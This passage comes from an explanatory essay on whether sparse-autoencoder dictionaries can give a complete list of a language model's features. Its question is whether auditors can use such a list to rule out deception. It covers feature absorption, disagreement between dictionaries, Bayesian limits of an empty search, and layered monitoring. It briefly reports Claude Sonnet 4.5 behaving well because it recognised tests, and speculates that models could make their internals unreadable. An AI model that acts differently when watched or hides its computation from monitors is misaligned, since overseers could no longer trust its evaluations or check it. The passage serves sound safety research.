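For Smith, much depends on whether researchers want "existence proofs or exhaustive guarantees". Suppose auditors find a dictionary entry that fires when a model is about to lie, and show by steering that it contributes to the lie. This is an important finding, and it requires only that this one feature is a readable direction. Finding no such entry would show that the model has no disposition to lie only if every relevant feature is a readable direction and the dictionary contains them all. Smith's objections therefore don't undermine the search for bad features, but they count heavily against a guarantee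 that a model has none.

### The pragmatic view

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, also rejects the guarantee, mainly because the tools are limited. He wrote the reply to Amodei, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, in a personal capacity. He grants that it would probably be much harder for a deceptive model to fake its internal processing than its answers. But he objects that people apply a strict standard to behavioural tests and a looser one to interpretability, which has serious flaws of its own.

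One flaw is that models seem to contain both a clean, readable part and a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviours. Nanda guesses that deception would belong to the clean part, but he does not know whether auditors would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. He doubts that interpretability or behavioural testing will become highly reliable for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough, where "highly reliable" roughly means a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. His forecast is tentative, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might one day inspect every entry of a dictionary in detail.

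A commenter on the post suggested that researchers with an incomplete list could run only the part of the model they understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, this would leave out any deception hidden in the other 0.1%. With a dictionary, this would mean feeding the rebuilt activations to the later layers in place of the original ones. Another commenter replied that existing explanations cover more like 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain.

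Nanda added that the rebuilt activations could carry hidden information. An entry's label describes what the entry responds to, but later layers can also use the exact strength at which it fires. If about 300 entries fire on a token and later layers distinguish only strong firing from weak, the strengths could carry up to 300 bits of information that no label describes. He also did not know what might emerge from combining many parts that each make sense alone. His main concern was whether anyone could reach 99.9% at all.

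His team later made a similar view its research strategy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the Google DeepMind team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active entries. In hindsight the team thought it had learned little from this. Perfect reconstruction would have been fantastic but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew what reducing the error without eliminating it meant for the intended uses. The error showed no signs of going away. Larger dictionaries captured concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, which suggested that the error contained real features.

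The team also mentions *self-repair*, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part, so the experiment is misleading about what the disabled part did. Current models also increasingly use long chains of reasoning, many turns of conversation and outside tools, which makes the computation that researchers would have to reverse-engineer much more complicated.

Google DeepMind's team now prefers to measure progress with *proxy tasks*, tasks on today's models that stand in for a problem expected with future ones. Its leading example comes from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for awareness of being tested, then subtracted that direction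 from the activations. The rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's team notes that the direction might have contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused some of the bad behaviour, though it does not think this happened. The experiment did not require a list of the model's features, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple direction.

The team still considers dictionaries a powerful way to find things nobody was looking for. For example, researchers studying made-up answers came across entries that fired depending on whether the model knew facts about the person or thing in question. But when researchers already know what they want to detect, the team thinks they usually do better to collect examples of it and train a probe. It concluded this partly because dictionaries performed poorly as detectors in its own tests.

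*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this strategy because interpretability needs extra resources and then has to compete with methods that look only at a model's behaviour. The work that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the team's own post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it. It says that "in a strictly technical sense" it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, which it believes is not needed to make advanced AI go well.

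### What an empty search is worth

If a partial catalogue is evidence, we can ask how much evidence it provides when auditors search it for a dangerous feature and find nothing. Suppose they think, before searching, that there is a 10% chance the model has such a feature, and that the search would reveal the feature 60% of the time if it were there.

Imagine 1,000 models in this position. About 100 have the feature, and the search finds it in 60 of them and misses it in 40. The other 900 do not have it, and their searches come up empty as well. Of the 940 models with an empty search, 40 have the feature, which is about 4.3%. The search has cut the probability by more than half. In general, if *p* is the probability beforehand and *d* is the chance that the search would reveal the feature, the probability after an empty search is

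p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If the search detects the feature only 5% of the time when it is present, it finds 5 of the 100 and misses 95. After an empty search, the probability that the feature is present is 95 in 995, or about 9.5%, barely below the auditors' starting 10%. To lower that probability to 0.1%, they would need a search that detects the feature about 99.1% of the time.

The calculation assumes at most one dangerous feature. With more, auditors have more chances to notice a problem. If a bad model had ten such features, and the search had an independent 5% chance of finding each, it would find at least one about 40% of the time. An empty search would then lower the probability that the model is bad to about 6.2%. But finding one of the ten would leave the other nine, so having several dangerous features also makes it harder to show that none are left.

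The calculation also assumes perfect labels. If the dictionary contains an entry for the feature 60% of the time, but the label alerts the auditors in only half of those cases, the search finds the feature 30% of the time. An empty search then leaves a probability of about 7.2%. Checking labels one by one may not reveal the problem, because each entry can look fine by itself. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on how language models write labels, describes one such case, feature absorption, in which an entry seems to track a concept but fails to fire on arbitrary exceptions, where another entry fires instead.

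The 5% figure is more realistic than the 60% figure for rare concepts because training reduces the average loss over a large sample of text. If two features are equally strong when present, but one occurs once in every thousand tokens and the other once in every ten million, an entry for the common feature reduces the average error about 10,000 times as much. A dictionary with limited entries will therefore tend to use them for common features. Novels and news reports often describe deception, but a feature that is active only while the model itself deceives someone might hardly occur in the sample.

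Auditors may miss a feature for other reasons too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model may contain a variable even if researchers find no clean entry for it, because they may have chosen the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset. Each of these mistakes lowers *d*, and auditors usually do not know its value. They can estimate it by planting a fault in a model and asking colleagues to find it without telling them what it is, but the estimate applies only to faults like the planted one.

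Some things can be proved about an incomplete dictionary. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) derives a mathematical bound, which it calls a certificate, for a language model that runs on rebuilt activations. The bound depends partly on the chance that a pool of entries collected on one set of inputs fails to cover the entries needed on another. In a test on Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, later layers were much easier to certify than early and middle ones. The certificate covers how faithfully the rebuilt version reproduces the model's predictions and behaviour, but not what the entries mean, so it would not help an auditor decide whether an entry stood for deception.

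### Several imperfect checks together

Because no single check is reliable, Nanda recommends combining checks that have different weaknesses, which he compares to layers of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Probes for known dangers take little enough compute to run all the time. When a probe fires, it can trigger a check that takes more compute, such as having another language model read the suspect model's written reasoning. Dictionaries could provide a slower audit that looks for anything unexpected. Developers can also put the same question to many copies of a model that cannot coordinate, and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

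This approach works well if the checks fail independently. Suppose that each of three checks catches 60% of the 100 bad models in the example, and that none raises false alarms. The first leaves 40 undetected, the second 16 and the third about 6. A model that passes all three then has about a 0.7% chance of having the feature, compared with 4.3% after one check. But if all three checks miss the same 40 models, the second and third add nothing. Nanda therefore wants interpretability even if it is no more accurate than other methods, as long as it makes different mistakes.

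It is hard to establish whether they are different. A model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them at once, and Nanda notes that a smart enough model might learn to arrange its internal computation so that interpretability tools cannot read it. One commenter worried that what a commercial model writes about its aims may be less trustworthy than what a research model writes, because companies train their products hard to sound friendly. Researchers in *AI control*, who design safeguards on the assumption that a model may be trying to evade them, usually prefer to rely on properties such as a model being unable to do a certain thing.

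Nanda repeated the recommendation in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, saying "We need a portfolio of different things". He described himself as a convert to probes, a simple and boring technique that works. Robert Wiblin, introducing the interview, reported that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field "is probably dead".

Some researchers agree with parts of both the enumerative and the pragmatic case. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments. They argue that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, which behavioural tests cannot provide. They consider interpretability necessary for such evidence but not yet sufficient, and they describe Google DeepMind's change of course as part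 of a retreat from verification.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if independent parties cannot check it reproducibly, or if what researchers observed does not support what they claim. A verdict of "no deception" would be fragile in the second way if it rested on finding no deception features in a partial catalogue. They want outside evaluators to add probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and *activation patching*, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. This remedy does not involve a complete list of features.

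### Where the three views part

The three views give different answers on each of the five premises of the enumerative argument.

| Premise | Complete list | No list to complete | Partial catalogue as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model has a definite list of features | Yes, although nobody has settled the definition | Doubtful, since concepts have no natural division into simple ones | Auditors can use a dictionary without deciding this |
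| 2. Researchers can finish the list | Perhaps, once they can undo superposition | More entries may only mean finer divisions | Unlikely, since larger dictionaries keep finding what smaller ones missed |
| 3. Nothing that matters lies outside the list | Probably, but researchers should test it | Doubtful, since tacit knowledge has no entry | Not with present dictionaries, though deception may lie in the readable part |
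| 4. The labels are correct | People can verify the important ones | Some entries have no meaning apart from their use in a circuit | Some will be wrong, so researchers should check them against behaviour |
| 5. Facts about entries add up to a fact about conduct | Yes, by way of circuits | Not always, since a goal may exist only at the level of the whole system | Uncertain, since readable parts may combine in unexpected ways |

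Different critics would need different evidence to change their minds. If researchers planted many kinds of fault and dictionary searches found 99% of them, Nanda and his colleagues would have good reason to give much more weight to a search that finds nothing. Smith could reply that the planted faults were all explicit. He would have more reason to reconsider if ever larger dictionaries converged on the same set of features, as the strong hypothesis seems to predict. Convergence alone would not show the pragmatists how often auditors overlook a dangerous entry. Proponents of a complete list need both results, as well as a way to show that a model cannot deceive through a combination of individually harmless habits.

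## Whether a model has one list of features

The first premise of the enumerative argument is that a model has a definite list of features that would be the same whoever compiled it. Nobody has such a list to compare a dictionary with, so researchers test the premise indirectly. They train several dictionaries on the same model, changing the number of entries or the random starting point, and check whether the entries agree.

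### How entries split

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 entries, all trained on their very small language model. The smallest had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The middle one had three and the largest had many more. The researchers call this *feature splitting*.

In the middle dictionary, one of the three entries fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The two predicted much the same next tokens, except that the digit entry gave little weight to further digits. The researchers attributed this to tokenization: two adjacent digits would normally form a single token, so a lone digit is usually followed by something else. They could not at first see any rule for the third entry, but it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces, which gave them a clue. When they decoded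 the texts on which each entry fired most, only the third entry's texts were readable. The model distinguished base64 that encodes text from other base64, which nobody had thought to look for.

The finer entries also made different words more likely. The smallest dictionary had an entry for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The largest had an entry for "the" in machine-learning text, which raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

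Features also split in large models. In Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the dictionary of 1 million features became two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million.

Bricken and colleagues did not think this threatened the premise. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A smaller dictionary would describe the same features with broader entries, as a small-scale map shows a city as one dot. If so, auditors could start with the broad entries and look at finer ones only where something seemed worrying, and the exact number of entries would matter less than one might think.

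This is a reasonable account of the base64 entries, but it fits less well with Bricken and colleagues' observation that entries sometimes merged as well as split from one dictionary to the next. The finer entries therefore did not form a simple tree under the broader ones.

### Why training favours narrow and merged entries

The training loss can produce both effects even if the model has a short, definite list of features. For example, a model might represent San Francisco in one direction at strength 1, and add the topic of the passage (tourism, house prices, earthquakes) in a perpendicular direction at strength 0.3. A dictionary could represent a passage about San Francisco tourism in three ways.

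| Entries that fire | Squared error | Total firing |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.09 | 1 |
| San Francisco, and tourism | 0 | 1.3 |
| San Francisco in passages about tourism | 0 | 1.04 |

The last row uses one entry that points along the sum of the two directions, whose length is √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.04. This entry removes the error with hardly any extra firing, so training will produce it unless the sparsity penalty is very strong or the dictionary has no spare entry. With ten topics, the model has eleven features, one for San Francisco and one for each topic, but the dictionary may have ten entries for San Francisco, none matching any of those features.

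Merging reduces the sparsity term more when the features are equally strong. Two perpendicular features that are both active at strength 1 add 2 to the term as separate entries, but only √2, about 1.41, as one merged entry. In general, separate entries at strengths *a* and *b* add *a* + *b*, and a merged entry adds √(a² + b²), which is always smaller when both features are active. Some newer autoencoders drop this penalty and instead limit how many entries can be active at once. This limit also favors merging, because a merged entry uses one place instead of two.

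In Smith's example of three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, such as "blue square", when six would be enough. With ten of each, it could have 100 entries instead of 20.

It may be impossible to tell from the activations alone which description is right. If every picture contains exactly one colour and one shape, always at the same strength, there are only nine activation vectors, and both dictionaries rebuild them perfectly. The autoencoder's loss doesn't measure what later layers do, so researchers would have to examine those layers to find out whether the model treats colour separately from shape, for instance by checking whether some circuit responds to blue whatever the shape.

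### Entries that skip cases

Merging does more damage when one feature never appears without another. The word "short" starts with S, so a feature for the word never appears without the feature for the letter. The dictionary can activate fewer entries by including some of the "starts with S" direction in the "short" entry and leaving the general entry inactive on that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that feature absorption arises this way.

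They first produced absorption in a toy model with four features at right angles, each of strength 1. One feature was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four entries recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only when the common one did, and changed nothing else. The common feature's entry stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's entry pointed along the sum of the two. Absorption reduces the total firing without making the rebuilt activations worse. Separate entries for the pair would fire by a total of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 on average. With absorption, the common entry fires at 1 on 20% of the inputs and the other at 1.41 on 5%, for a total of about 0.27. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this kind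 of setup.

Chanin and colleagues tested real models on naming the first letter of a word, a task where they could check every answer. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and compared them with published dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries for each layer. None of the dictionaries matched the probes.

One entry looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of true cases caught, was 0.81. An entry that never fired wrongly would get that score if it missed about a third of the cases. This one fired on most S words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. A different entry, for "short" and its variants, fired instead. Its direction had only about a fifth as much in common with the probe's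 direction as the main entry's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount to the "starts with S" signal. Switching off the "short" entry badly hurt the model's ability to name the letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the part of the entry that lay along the probe's direction.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary the group tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it counts a case only if the main entry does not activate at all and a single other entry clearly takes over. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of 26, because the model has moved the letter information to a different token.

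Ordinary splitting is less of a problem, as Chanin and colleagues note. They found one entry for lowercase L and another for capital L, and an auditor who reads both labels has covered the letter. With absorption, the general entry has a sensible label and is usually right when it fires, so most checks of its label would pass. But it misses some cases, and an entry whose label concerns something else covers them.

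A model that sometimes gives false financial advice might have an entry labelled "misleading the user". If an entry for pension products has absorbed the deception in that advice, an auditor who monitors the "misleading the user" entry will miss it, and the pension entry will look harmless. The auditor might correctly show that the "misleading the user" entry plays no part in the circuit that writes financial advice, and wrongly conclude that deception plays no part either. Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as a case where users need to know that an entry tracks all of it. They could find the gaps in the S entry only because anyone can check whether a word starts with S, and nobody has a comparable way to check for deception.

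The best-known attempt to fix this is the *Matryoshka* autoencoder, which trains a series of dictionaries, each contained in the next. For example, the first few thousand entries have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then the first ten thousand, and so on. If "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is not, the general entry has to fire on "short", because nothing else in that dictionary can represent the first letter. This helps only when the general entry is in a smaller dictionary than the specific one, and two entries that first appear in the same dictionary can still absorb each other.

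### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries only give a finer view of the same features. If so, every entry in a large dictionary would correspond to something in a small one. By *canonical* they mean a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and two for Gemma-2-2B.

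Their first method, *stitching*, takes an entry from a larger dictionary and adds it to a smaller one. If the error falls, the entry adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the researchers can use the new entry to replace the old entries it overlaps with. Testing every combination would take too much computing, so they sorted entries by how closely their directions matched. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the next size down, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". Some of the entries with matches resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" entry would resemble both "blue" and "square".

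The second method uses the dictionary as training data. The group trained a small autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, to rebuild the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary from only 2,304 more basic ones, using about four for each entry. The meta-SAE split an entry for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It split an entry for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

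As a test, they gave a language model the descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it to pick the entry from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 entries, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The basic directions also resembled the entries of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. These results are good evidence that many entries in large dictionaries are compounds. They are weaker evidence about what the model itself uses, because the meta-SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, and a direction can be the sum of two others without the model treating it that way. For example, a model might well have both a feature for Einstein and a feature for scientists.

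Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list, and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task. They were unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two small models, and none of their dictionaries were as large as those Templeton and colleagues trained.

### Dictionaries from different starting points

If a model's activations determine one best list of features, autoencoders that start training from different random weights should learn nearly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 32,768 entries, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

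The entries of a dictionary have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs the entries of the two dictionaries one to one and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and the pair's cosine similarity was at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 42% of the entries were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 entries on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

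They then trained seven more dictionaries on the Pythia layer. About 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the fitted curve suggested that adding more dictionaries would not bring this figure to zero. The entries without counterparts tended to be the ones that fired least often, although some fired frequently.

The unmatched entries had worse-scoring labels on average, but some were meaningful. One had a good label for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, so anyone who trained only that dictionary would have missed the feature. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a universal list of the features the model truly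 uses.

Auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same circuit if they used dictionaries from two different training runs. Combining many dictionaries would help, but new entries were still appearing across the nine in this experiment.

Defenders of the premise can point out that agreement between dictionaries depends on the method. Dictionaries trained with the original sparsity penalty agreed more than those with a fixed number of active entries. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of entries recurred in GPT-2 dictionaries, which were smaller and used the original penalty. Longer training also increased agreement, but larger dictionaries agreed less. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares dictionaries that differ only in their random seeds, found that stability depends heavily on how the dictionaries are trained.

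Better recipes may therefore remove some of the disagreement. However, even if a recipe made every run agree, that would not show that the runs had found the model's own features, because they might all make the same merges, such as returning nine entries for coloured shapes every time. Agreement can also have an accidental cause. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same random seed for every dictionary in its published collection, and they suspect this partly explains why another group found matching entries in neighbouring layers.

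Bricken and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in the two small models that had matching entries for Arabic script. For each of the 4,096 entries in the first model's dictionary, they looked for the entry in the second model's dictionary that fired most similarly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. So a typical entry had a recognisably similar one in a separate model, which would be surprising if dictionaries divided up activations arbitrarily.

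The two results are less contradictory than they look. Bricken and colleagues used small dictionaries and the original penalty, which both favour agreement, and they let several entries share the same best match. They also compared when entries fire, while Paulo and Belrose compared directions, and Suvorikova and colleagues proved that these two comparisons can give different results. For example, two entries in the small models both fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations. Their firing had a correlation of 0.98, but their direct effects on the next token were negatively correlated. The only effect that mattered was a higher probability of a full stop, which both entries had.

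### Features that are curves

Different starting points could also lead to different entries because some features are not single directions. Leask and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found that when a group of entries rebuilds GPT-2's activations for the names of the days of the week, the rebuilt activations form a cycle. A cycle makes sense because Sunday comes just before Monday, and a straight line would put them at opposite ends.

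Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, each at distance 1 from the centre. A dictionary can rebuild all of them exactly with seven entries, one per day. It can also use four entries, pointing up, down, left and right, of which at most two fire at a time. Those four directions would work just as well if they were rotated by 10 degrees. The same circle in the model can therefore appear in a dictionary as four entries or as seven.

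With the weekdays, the sparsity penalty at least favours the seven-entry answer, because only one entry then has to fire, at strength 1. A quantity that varies smoothly, such as the time of day, has no natural set of points at which to place the entries. Two training runs could place the same number of entries at different positions around the circle and rebuild the activations about equally well. Paulo and Belrose suggest that, if such features exist, dictionaries trained from different starting points may divide them into directions differently. A feature that varies in two ways, such as by time of day and season, would lie on a surface, which would leave even more freedom in where to place the entries.

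A model could have a definite list of features even if some of them are curved. "Day of the week" could be a single item on the list, represented by a circle in a plane instead of a direction. But a sparse autoencoder returns only directions, so the entries that auditors count would not be the items on the list, and somebody would have to recognise which entries belong together. Smooth quantities could also take up a great many entries.

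### Tests where the true list is known

Dictionaries may disagree because the model has no definite list of features, or because it has one that the autoencoders fail to find. To separate these explanations, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used features they had invented. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four widely used kinds of autoencoder, including Matryoshka, on these activations, giving each exactly 3,200 entries and the right number of active ones.

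When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds rebuilt the activations fairly well, explaining about 67% of the variance, but found almost none of the features. One of the three had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries and sets the rest to zero.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four autoencoders then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The Matryoshka autoencoder did slightly better than the others on moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones. This is weak evidence about whether nesting prevents absorption, because absorption occurs only when one feature implies another,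 and the artificial features occurred independently.

These experiments had a definite list of features by construction, and most of the autoencoders missed it. The disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found is therefore only weak evidence that language models have no such list. It is much stronger evidence that an auditor can't treat today's dictionaries as the list, if there is one. TopK succeeded in the easy version, so that evidence is less general, but on real models TopK was among the kinds of autoencoder that agreed least between starting points.

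A trained dictionary may still be close to the correct list of features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used the directions from trained autoencoders as the starting point for a slower, more exact method of finding features in artificial data. When the method started from a TopK dictionary, its recovery score rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. When it started from random directions, the score began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. Both starting points led to the same final answer, as expected if the data had one correct list. The comparison used a small number of artificial features.

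### Dictionaries with random parts

With a real model, researchers judge a dictionary by indirect scores, such as how well it rebuilds activations and how well its labels predict when its entries fire. If the entries are features of the model, they should score much better than entries that researchers have deliberately prevented from becoming features. Two groups have made this comparison in different ways.

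Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained dictionaries on language models with random weights. These models had no learned features, yet the dictionary entries were about as easy to label as those from trained models, and the usual quality scores were broadly similar. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so an entry can fire reliably on one word and get a good label without reflecting anything learned in training.

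The later conference version has a more careful title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and claims the similarity in many settings but not all. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the procedure used to write and score the labels. That account is second-hand, but it fits the narrower title.

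Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 entries. In one version, they fixed every entry's direction at its random starting value. In another, they fixed the encoder, which determines when an entry fires. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The randomised versions scored 0.87 on labels, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on finding a concept with a few entries, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others.

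The soft-frozen dictionary, which supplies the most striking comparisons, is far from random, so these figures need careful interpretation. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by about 37 degrees, and can have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction that was perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen entries could still learn a lot.

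Fixing the directions completely reduced performance more. The share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell from between 0.72 and 0.74 to between 0.57 and 0.62. The encoder could still learn when each entry should fire, which helps explain why people could label the entries. However, the fully fixed directions matched the trained ones at finding a concept with a single entry in at least one setting, with a score of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of entries, some will line up with a given concept by chance. They present the work as a critique of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

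Later work has found tests on which trained dictionaries do score higher, though by varying amounts. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) evaluates dictionaries by removing entries and measuring the effect on the model. A trained dictionary scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one but only 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one, so the size of the advantage depended on how tightly the researchers had held the comparison dictionary's directions in place.

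In a separate experiment, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the dictionary entries that noticeably affected the model's output. The trained dictionary had 328. Replacing its directions with random ones reduced the count by 31%, to 225, so the learned directions mattered, but most of the count did not depend on them. The same method did not help find true features. On artificial data with 500 features, 50 of which affected the output, none of the 24 dictionaries had an entry pointing in nearly the same direction as any of those 50.

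Trained dictionaries differed most clearly from dictionaries with frozen random directions in a test by Makelov and colleagues, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. The test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". The trained dictionaries were markedly better at controlling this behaviour through a few entries. Researchers had already worked out the circuit behind the behaviour, so they knew which properties of the sentence a good dictionary should separate. Nobody yet has a circuit for deception that could be used for such a test.

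## Whether the list can be finished

Even if a model has one definite list of features, auditors can use it to rule something out only if they have the complete list. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues ran the first large test of how complete a dictionary of features can be. They found clear gaps in their largest dictionary and a rule for roughly estimating how much larger it would have to be to close them.

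### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team trained all three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model, where it expected to find abstract concepts. It also chose a point where the activations have fewer values than the neuron outputs, so that training takes less compute.

The compute needed for training is proportional to the number of dictionary entries multiplied by the number of training steps. Each step uses new activations, so more steps also need more text. The researchers tried many combinations of entries and steps to find which gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Each time the compute doubled, the lowest loss they could reach fell by about the same proportion, a pattern called a *scaling law*. As compute grew, the best number of entries rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these results to choose the number of steps for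 the largest dictionary.

Many of the entries were *dead*, meaning they never fired on a large sample of text, in this case 10 million tokens. Researchers call the others *live*.

| Entries | Dead | Live entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many entries as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Some of the dead entries may have had a use. An entry for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million, so the researchers would count it as dead.

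### What the largest dictionary missed

Larger dictionaries had finer versions of old concepts, such as the eleven San Francisco entries, and also new concepts. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of entries about earthquakes, while the smallest had nothing similar in the same region.

The researchers tested whether a dictionary had an entry for a concept by giving the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noting the five entries that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote labels for those entries, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, was just specific enough to count, but one with "such as" in place of "especially" was not.

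Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Templeton and colleagues took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found.

The 60% is approximate, because the search would have missed a borough's entry if it fired sixth most strongly or had a poor label. But auditors looking for a dangerous entry would depend on the same kind of label, so they would also miss one that was poorly labelled.

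### How common a concept has to be

The researchers then asked what determines whether a concept has an entry. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. They preferred names with one common meaning, although "lead" was still a problem.

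Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had entries, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The pattern was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries, or about once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once in 12 million for the largest. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live entries, the curves relating frequency to the chance of an entry nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

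Templeton and colleagues speculate that the explanation may be Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the *n*th most common item in a collection is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary uses its *N* live entries for the *N* most common concepts, the rarest concept with an entry will have a frequency of roughly 1/*N*.

Olah guessed that his name appears at most once in a hundred million tokens. If it appears once in that many, a dictionary would need about 100 million live entries to have an even chance of including one for him, eight times as many as the largest dictionary had.

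When a concept had no feature in a dictionary, the study could not establish whether the dictionary had failed to learn the feature or the model had never formed it. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Claude 3 Sonnet's, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. The London boroughs are better evidence of missed features, because the model clearly knew them.

### What a billion live entries would cost

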